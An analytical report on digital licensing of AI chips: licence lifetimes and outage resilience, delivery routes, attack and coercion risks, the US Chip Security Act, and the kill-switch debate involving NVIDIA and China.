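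The certificate expired at 13:30 Japanese time, and SoftBank's switches failed nine minutes later. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that service returned at 18:04 and that carriers in 11 countries had the same failure simultaneously. The outage affected about 30.6 million lines, according to the minutes of a review by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (2019).

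SoftBank told the ministry that one expired certificate had stopped the whole network. The certificate protected a link inside each switch, and without it the switch could no longer monitor itself. The switch treated this as a system fault and restarted. SoftBank had switches in eastern and western Japan that could take over from each other, but they all ran the same software and failed together. Phones then moved to the older 3G network and overloaded it.

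Alarms from the surrounding equipment made the source hard to find, and SoftBank's engineers took over two hours to identify the switches. They then reinstalled an older version of the software, which had no such certificate, and finished about two hours later.

Ericsson had built the certificate into the software, and SoftBank had no way to see its expiry date. Ofcom found that nobody had told O2 about it either, and concluded that O2 had met its legal duties. SoftBank now tests new software with the date set in the future. The minutes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) include a warning that such tests could miss a hidden malfunction timed for one day, such as Christmas, and a remark that the certificate could simply have had a longer life.

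A licensing authority has less freedom, because it can stop chips only if their licences expire. It also cannot copy SoftBank's repair of going back to software without the check, because rollback protection prevents this. It could at least ensure that owners can always see how much allowance their chips have left.

### From the chip to the authority and back

A licence request goes from the chip through the operator's server to the authority, and the licences return the same way. Each part of the route needs different protection:

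| Part of the route | Secrecy | Authenticity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonces from the chip | Not needed | Proof of which chip made them | Needed for each renewal |
| Operator's server | Only for business details | Not needed | Needed, but replaceable |
| Authority's signing equipment | Needed for the authorisation key | Needed for the list of approved requests | Needed for each renewal |
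| Licences on their way back | Not needed | A valid signature | Needed, by any route |

The operator's server can be quite ordinary, since Petrie treats everything outside the security blocks as untrusted.

The authority needs to know which chip a nonce came from. Petrie's main blocks contain no secret, so they cannot sign their nonces. An approved owner might therefore obtain licences for smuggled chips by claiming the licences were for approved chips that were switched off. Signing the list of nonces with the chip's attestation key could prevent this, but the scheme would then also depend on keeping that key safe.

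### How long a licence should last

Suppose that a licence lets a chip run for $V$ days and that the owner renews it every $R$ days, which brings the allowance back up to $V$. Just after a renewal, the chip has $V$ days left. Just before the next one, it has $V - R$. An outage can begin at any point in between, so a chip that runs continuously will survive for

$$V - R \;\leq\; \text{days of running} \;\leq\; V.$$

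With $V = 7$ and $R = 1$, it survives an outage of at least six days.

The same formula applies when the authority withdraws permission, because the chip again receives no new licences. The owner can keep running it for six to seven days. Every extra day of protection against outages therefore also gives an owner who has lost permission an extra day of computing.

Renewing more often improves the trade-off slightly. To ensure that chips always have at least six days left on their licences, an authority that renews every three days would need to issue nine-day licences, and a disapproved owner could run for up to nine days. With hourly renewal, licences of six days and one hour would be enough, but the authority would have to issue 24 times as many as with daily renewal.

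Engineers who sign internet domain names face a similar choice. In *DNSSEC Operational Practices, Version 2*, Kolkman (2012) advises them to consider how soon somebody would notice a failure and how long the repair would take, allowing for long weekends. Together these could easily take a few days. O2's outage suggests a lower minimum, since two-day licences renewed daily would just have outlasted it. But O2 had its supplier's help and faced no adversary, so other repairs could take longer.

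Some DNSSEC signers also vary the lifetimes of their signatures slightly, so that the signatures do not all expire together. If a chip authority did the same with its licences, the first few chips to stop would give some warning before the rest stopped.

The formula assumes that each renewal tops up the allowance, whereas Petrie's blocks add the licensed amount to whatever is left. A chip that received a seven-day licence every day would gain seven days and use one. After 30 renewals it would have

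$$7 + 30 \times 6 = 187 \text{ days}.$$

To avoid this, the authority could issue one seven-day licence at the start and one-day licences after that, or the blocks could have a maximum allowance. Unused licences cause the same problem. With two spare seven-day licences, an owner could run a chip for up to 21 days after the authority withdrew permission.

The allowance also runs down with work rather than calendar days. If a chip stays switched on but works only half the time, its final seven days' allowance could last two weeks.

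### A power cut during an outage

Chips in Petrie's 2025 design restart with no allowance after losing power. If the network is down when a chip restarts, the chip stops at once, whether its last licence was for a week or a year.

Chips don't have to lose power all together for this to matter. Imagine a six-day network outage at a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a one-in-thirty chance of restarting on any day. Under seven-day licences renewed daily, no chip would run out of allowance. But the share that restarted at least once, and could not resume work, would be

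$$1 - \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^6 \approx 18\%,$$

or about 1,800 chips. A training run that needed all 10,000 might stop on the first day.

A single storm, fire or attack can also cut off both power and communications. Batteries and generators make a complete power cut less likely, and the operator can postpone maintenance that requires a restart. Neither measure would prevent restarts caused by faults in individual machines.

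Restoring the network would not immediately restore every chip. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each had restarted, they would need a billion signatures. Equipment with just enough capacity for Petrie's normal load of 23,000 signatures a second would take 12 hours to produce them. The authority would need spare capacity or have to bring chips back in stages, as O2 did with its customers.

It would help if the chip could store its allowance, but Petrie notes in the 2024 paper that this requires rewritable memory that survives a power cut and that nobody outside the chip can change. In the paper's design, the chip can instead restart on a spare licence, though this requires some stockpiling. Allowing a free hour of use after every restart would be simpler, but the owner could then run the chip indefinitely by restarting it repeatedly. To prevent this, the chip would have to keep a permanent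 count of the free hours, and the write-once memory available for this is limited.

### Satellites, couriers, relays and reserves

A satellite link is the quickest replacement for a broken cable. For 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, the requests would total about 1 gigabyte and the licences 6.4 gigabytes. At 10 million bits a second, the requests would take 13 minutes to send and the licences 85 minutes. The site could therefore recover from restarts as well as renew licences. However, jamming can block a satellite link, and the link doesn't help if the authority has failed.

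A courier with a storage device can carry the same data without any network. If the authority is a day's journey away, the round trip takes two days, well within a seven-day licence. But if the nonces are random, a chip that restarted during the trip would presumably generate new ones and reject the licence. If chips restarted once a month, about 7% would have this problem. Petrie's 2024 licences have no nonce, so the courier could make a one-way trip and the licences would still work after a restart.

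A local relay is a server at or near the data centre. If it only stores and forwards messages, it can hold licences that have already arrived, but it cannot answer a new nonce while the outside link is down. To do that, it needs its own signing key and the authority's permission to use it. Chips could then restart normally during an outage, but a valuable key would be in a building that the owner may control. The authority would have to put the key in tamper-resistant hardware and limit how much work the relay could license before it next contacts the authority.

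Emergency licences are signed in advance and kept for a crisis. They suit designs that use serial numbers or counts, because nobody can sign a licence for a random nonce that does not exist yet. If the owner keeps them, they are just a stockpile. An inspector or another independent person could keep them instead and release them only after confirming the emergency. With seven-day licences and a three-day reserve, an owner who deceived or bribed that person could run the chips for ten days after losing permission.

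For most sites, satellite links and couriers seem the better first choice because neither needs a new signing key. A limited relay makes sense where frequent restarts would otherwise stop important work.

### How Cisco licenses disconnected equipment

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, already delivers licences to customers who keep their equipment off the internet. Normally a device contacts Cisco directly, reports which licences it is using every 30 days and receives an authorisation that lasts 90 days. In the notation above, $V = 90$ and $R = 30$, so the authorisation remains valid for at least 60 days after contact is lost.

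Banks, utilities and governments often run a licence server inside their own network instead. The server exchanges signed files with Cisco over a network or by hand. Cisco gives the server certificates that let it establish trust with the devices, so the devices need not contact Cisco.

At the most isolated sites, staff copy codes between the device and Cisco's website. The device produces a request code in characters chosen to be easy to type correctly. Cisco returns a signed authorisation for that device, and no further contact is necessary. To use the licence elsewhere, staff cancel it on the device and give Cisco the resulting confirmation code. For more than about 30 devices, Cisco recommends a local server because copying becomes too much work.

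Outages do little harm to most Cisco hardware, which only records error messages when an authorisation expires, although some software products stop customers from adding features. Each device also has an identity certificate, which lasts a year and normally renews after six months. Warnings become more frequent as the certificate nears expiry and appear every hour on the last day, whereas Ericsson's customers had no such warning.

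Features subject to US export restrictions get stricter treatment. For example, some foreign government customers need special authorisation from Cisco before they can turn on strong encryption. Cisco's guide to its local server explains how this works without a network connection. The server records the device's request and tells the device to check back every hour. An administrator then exchanges files with Cisco by hand, and the server passes on the decision. According to the guide, under 1% of customers need this process.

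Cisco's system shows that local servers and carried files are practical, even for functions that need government permission. It is weaker evidence for AI chips that halt completely without a licence, because a delayed file rarely stops a Cisco device from doing its basic job.

### What ten kilobytes could reveal

A dishonest manufacturer could hide stolen data in the nonces that each chip described by Petrie (2025) sends out, which total about 10 kilobytes per request. With 100,000 chips each making two requests a day, about 2 gigabytes would leave an isolated site daily. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so leaking it would take about 500 days. But the key that decrypts the model may be only 32 bytes long, the size of two nonces. Limiting the volume of requests would therefore protect the model much better than it would protect the key.

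Petrie's 2024 design largely avoids the problem, because the owner can request licences by sending a list of device numbers it already knows. If the authority also wanted attestation to detect stockpiling, the signed reports would contain some unpredictable data, though far less than thousands of nonces would.

Another solution is to use blocks that build their nonces from a permanent count. The owner could calculate what each nonce should be and refuse to send anything else. The authority could also calculate the nonces itself and send licences in through a one-way link. However, it could then sign licences for future counts, so it would again have to guard against stockpiling.

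With random nonces, signing once for many blocks would reduce the risk as well as the authority's workload. The owner's server could condense all the site's nonces into one 32-byte code and send only that, instead of a gigabyte per round. Nobody could recover hidden data from the code, and the owner could check the software that produced it.

### Sabotage and coercion

An attacker who blocks licence delivery for long enough can stop chips without the authorisation key. With seven-day licences renewed daily, chips that had not restarted would begin to stop after six days, and all those in continuous use would stop within the following day. At an assumed rental price of \$2 an hour, a million halted chips would cost their owners \$48 million a day. This damage would end once licences arrived, unlike the damage from permanently losing the key, so an attacker could also use a blockade for extortion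 by demanding payment to let deliveries resume.

Governments could apply similar pressure by ordering a network company to block a particular customer's licences, or by stopping couriers at the border. The delivery service could also delay one customer's licences and blame a technical fault. Petrie suggests that manufacturers distribute the licences. Under this arrangement they would not approve customers, but they could still withhold licences that the authority had approved.

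A licence does not need to be secret, so the authority could publish it in several countries, broadcast it by satellite and let anyone carry a copy. No single distributor could then block it. The owner would still need a way to send nonces out, and publication would not help if somebody coerced the authority into refusing to sign.

Emergency licences and relays, like the root key's fallbacks, could give an attacker a reason to cause an emergency. The authority should therefore decide in advance who may release those licences or raise a relay's limit, and how much extra work they may allow. These people and the couriers would need protection from threats.

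## The US Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress may soon pass, would require checks that nobody has smuggled exported AI chips to countries such as China. It would not let a licensing authority refuse licences, so that would need another law. But the bill has helped to start a dispute about kill switches between American politicians, NVIDIA and the Chinese government, and a licensing law would have to settle that dispute.

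### From May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that regulators should track chips and prevent them from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. The bill that followed dealt only with finding smuggled chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later, with Foster and six others from both parties, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill.

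The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to a July report republished in *Tech* (2026) by Senator Jim Banks's office, senators would add it to their version along with two other bills. One would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the other would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines. President Trump had not endorsed any of the three by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

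On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last senior lawmaker to accept the three bills, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland. They also said that the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. Negotiators had not yet released the final defence bill, and Congress still had to pass it and send it to the president.

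### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least \$1 billion of NVIDIA's chips had reached China in three months. At \$30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year. Smuggled chips often cost more, so the true number may be lower, but the two estimates are roughly consistent.

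Prosecutions give firmer evidence of how smugglers work, but they don't show how common smuggling is. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least \$160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, a week before the committee's vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

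The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. It also mentions three people charged with plotting to send China 600 chips worth \$170 million. The 600 were probably servers, since the average price of about \$283,000 is closer to that of an eight-chip server than that of a single chip.

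Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

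### What the bill would require

Huizenga's draft of 28 June 2026, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the bill in detail, though the final text may differ. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips, and computers containing them, that are exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would verify whether the chip or computer had been illegally diverted to China, another country under an American arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce named.

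The Secretary could accept several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular declarations by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips (the bill calls these "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip);
- location checks, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply;
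- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ kilometres}.$$

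A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in Beijing. If the chip signed its reply with its device key, a dummy server could not answer for it, although one might fool an auditor who only counted machines. But a slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

The bill makes location checks only one option, so it is looser than some earlier drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published a draft amendment in August 2025 that would have required every exported chip to permit location verification. Rehman (2026) has no legal experience, but raises an objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that does not require any. "Periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

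The deadlines have also become longer. The original bill gave the Secretary 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the June draft allows a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
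| Final rules, with mechanisms required for exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger safeguards | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Any requirement to adopt those safeguards | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

The June draft is also weaker than the committee's March version on reporting. In the March passage that Rehman quotes, the final rules had to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under the June draft, the rules "may" include this duty but do not have to.

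The Secretary could waive any of the requirements only after finding that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules do not cover. The Secretary would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver.

The study of stronger safeguards would examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. It would also have to estimate what it would cost to defeat each safeguard on a large scale, which is close to the test that Rohlf and Petrie apply to licensing. The Secretary would then repeat the study every year for three years.

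The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more employees at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. They would cost \$12 million through 2031. Ten people might be enough to write rules and follow up on reports, but an authority that continually decided which of a million chips could run would presumably need many more.

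### Licences, remote disabling and keys

The June draft does not require licences or kill switches. One clause states that nothing in the draft directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". Its examples are kill switches and geofencing, which makes a chip work only in permitted places. A mechanism that halts a chip when it lacks a licence also fits this description.

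However, the clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism. After studying stronger safeguards, the Secretary may require those that seem appropriate, and the study can cover any method of preventing "unauthorized use". An official who wanted licensing could argue that an expiring licence prevents such use. A chipmaker could reply that the bill is about detecting diversion, and that a licence check alone does not locate a chip. The chipmaker's reading seems stronger, since Congress is unlikely to have singled out kill switches if it meant to leave the choice open, but a court might have to decide.

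The Commerce Department can already attach conditions to an export licence, and the June draft leaves its other enforcement powers intact. It might therefore try to make a digital licence a condition of exporting some chips even if the Chip Security Act did not authorise this. Such a condition would not help regulators halt dangerous AI development inside the United States, and nor would the Act, which excludes chips located there.

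The June draft contains no rules for guarding keys. It directs the Secretary to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when considering stronger safeguards, but it doesn't require hardware security modules, a quorum or a revocation plan. Even location checks depend on keys, because the server must identify which chip has answered.

The Secretary could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks keeping it should be compulsory, because the record could help to verify a future treaty. But a thief or foreign government could use the record to find the chips, so it would need almost as much protection as a signing key.

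### What sponsors and chipmakers want

The bill's supporters see it as a way to keep selling chips abroad without supplying China's armed forces. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that exporters need confidence about where their chips end up. The original bill also suggested that better detection could let the government relax export controls and approve larger shipments to more countries. Looser controls would give honest buyers a reason to accept tracking, but the June draft only calls for recommendations from the Secretary about relaxing them.

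In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's staff privately told him during technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes their answer as "yeah, of course we can do this".

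Foster's account is open to doubt because he wants the bill to pass, NVIDIA's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. It became more plausible at the end of November, when NVIDIA said that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location software. The association's objection may still be partly right. A manufacturer can locate chips in a cooperative data centre much more easily than it can guarantee that no smuggler will fake a chip's location, and smaller manufacturers may not have NVIDIA's software. The objection is weakest against audits, which are already established and tested.

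Huang argues more broadly that export controls, by keeping NVIDIA out of China, give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market in which to improve its products. This argument applies mainly to bans on sales, but it would also apply to tracking or licensing if foreign customers bought Huawei's chips to avoid American control.

### China's questions about the H20

China's reaction to NVIDIA's H20 chip gives some evidence of whether buyers would do this. NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, to comply with American export controls. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden means of access or control. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that NVIDIA could already locate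 its chips and shut them down remotely.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 had one. In August, Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and NVIDIA reportedly asked suppliers to pause production. In September, the regulator reportedly told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another chip NVIDIA had designed for China.

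This suggests that a government may object to foreign control before it exists. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the security questions may have been partly a pretext. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

Chinese companies seem to have been less reluctant than their government. After the Trump administration allowed sales of the more powerful H200, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times. According to a congressional summary of testimony by NVIDIA's lawyer Tim Teter, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions the US government planned to attach to H200 sales, so at least some buyers were willing to negotiate over conditions to get better chips. But none of these chips needed regular licences from Washington to keep running,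 and a company that would accept an audit might still refuse to let a foreign authority stop its data centre.

### NVIDIA's comparison with the Clipper chip

On 5 August 2025, five days after the Chinese summons, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that NVIDIA's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in control the owner cannot refuse is a permanent weakness that hostile governments and criminals could exploit. He distinguished such controls from features such as remotely erasing a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. He cited the history of the Clipper chip to support his argument.

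In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen to them. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury. Police with legal authority to tap a telephone could obtain both halves and decrypt its calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside government bought Clipper telephones, and the government had abandoned the scheme by 1996.

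Clipper's keys and a licensing authority's key would give their holders different powers:

| | Clipper | Chip licensing |
|---|---|---|
| What the government holds | A copy of each chip's decryption key | One key, or a few, for signing licences |
| What a thief could do | Listen to private calls | Run chips without permission |
| What happens if the government loses the keys | The police lose access, but telephones still work | Chips stop when their allowances run out |
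| How the government could abuse its power | By listening secretly | By refusing licences |

The comparison is misleading on privacy, because an authorisation key does not decrypt anything. Someone who stole it could not read an owner's data or copy an AI model. They could not stop chips either, because in Petrie's designs the key can only extend a chip's permission to run. Reber's warning applies better to a kill switch that works by a remote "off" command, since anyone who stole the key for that command could stop every chip that received it.

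The comparison with Clipper is much stronger on the concentration of power. A government that lost or withheld Clipper's keys could not disable any telephones, whereas a licensing authority could stop a whole fleet of chips by not issuing licences. Reber's worry about a single point of failure is therefore justified. Sharing control among several governments would reduce the danger only if they did not all fail at once or threaten to withhold approval.

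NVIDIA's chips already rely on a central secret, the key that NVIDIA uses to sign their firmware, and a malicious update signed with it could presumably disable them. Owners can usually decline an update they distrust and keep using their chips, but under a licensing scheme they would still need the next licence even if they distrusted the authority issuing it.

Clipper's failure should also worry supporters of licensing. The flaw Blaze found let the chip's user escape the government's control, rather than letting criminals steal the government's keys. A smuggler would want to escape control of a licensed accelerator in the same way. Clipper was also voluntary, so people who disliked it could use other encryption. Buyers of licensed chips would look for alternatives too, and with more reason, since their whole business might depend on the next licence.

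### What a licensing law would have to add

The Chip Security Act does not let anyone stop a chip from running, so it leaves open several matters that Foster's planned licensing bill would have to settle.

A law requiring digital licences for AI chips would first have to name who may refuse one and for what reasons. Refusing a digital licence would disable equipment that someone has already bought, whereas refusing an export licence only prevents a future sale. American owners would probably argue in court that disabling their equipment amounts to taking their property. A narrow list of grounds, such as proven smuggling or a specified danger from a training run, would make refusals easier to defend and harder to misuse in a trade dispute. The law should also state whether the licensing authority can refuse a whole country at once.

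Owners would then need notice and a quick appeal. The June draft would apply the administrative rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempt export-control decisions from most of the usual requirements for public procedure and judicial review. Someone refused an export licence normally has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. A chip with a seven-day allowance would stop more than five weeks before that period ended. The authority could keep issuing one-day licences until it decided the appeal, except where the danger was urgent. This would give a smuggler who appealed some extra computing time.

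Mistakes would be common if a failed location check automatically led to a licence refusal. If slow connections caused one in a thousand correctly located chips to fail the check on a given day, a fleet of a million would produce 1,000 false alarms. The June draft would give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they had to report a failure. A licensing law should give them at least as much time before their chips are disabled, and should require a person to review the evidence.

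The law would also have to specify who pays for a wrongful shutdown. At \$2 an hour for each chip, stopping 10,000 chips would cost their owner \$480,000 a day. The US government is generally immune from claims over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement, so an owner might recover nothing unless Congress provided compensation. Owners could pay into a compensation fund. An annual fee of \$10 on each of a million chips would raise \$10 million a year, enough to compensate this owner for about three weeks. A failure that stopped all million chips would exhaust the fund within hours, and only a government could cover the rest.

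An independent auditor would have to check the key holder. If the key holder were an American authority, a congressional auditor could have the right to compare every signature with an approved application. Foreign owners might not trust an auditor from the same government, so the law could let other countries send observers, much as outsiders watch the use of the internet's root key. The auditor would need the power to report suspicious refusals as well as suspicious licences, because the signing equipment has no record of a signature that was never made.

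Finally, the authority would need its own duties after a breach. The June draft lets the Secretary require companies to report tampering with their chips, but it does not require the government to tell companies if somebody steals its record of the chips' locations. Federal agencies must already notify Congress within seven days of a major security incident. A licensing law should set a shorter deadline for warning chip owners that the authority has lost its key, because a chip with a seven-day allowance could otherwise stop before its owner was warned.
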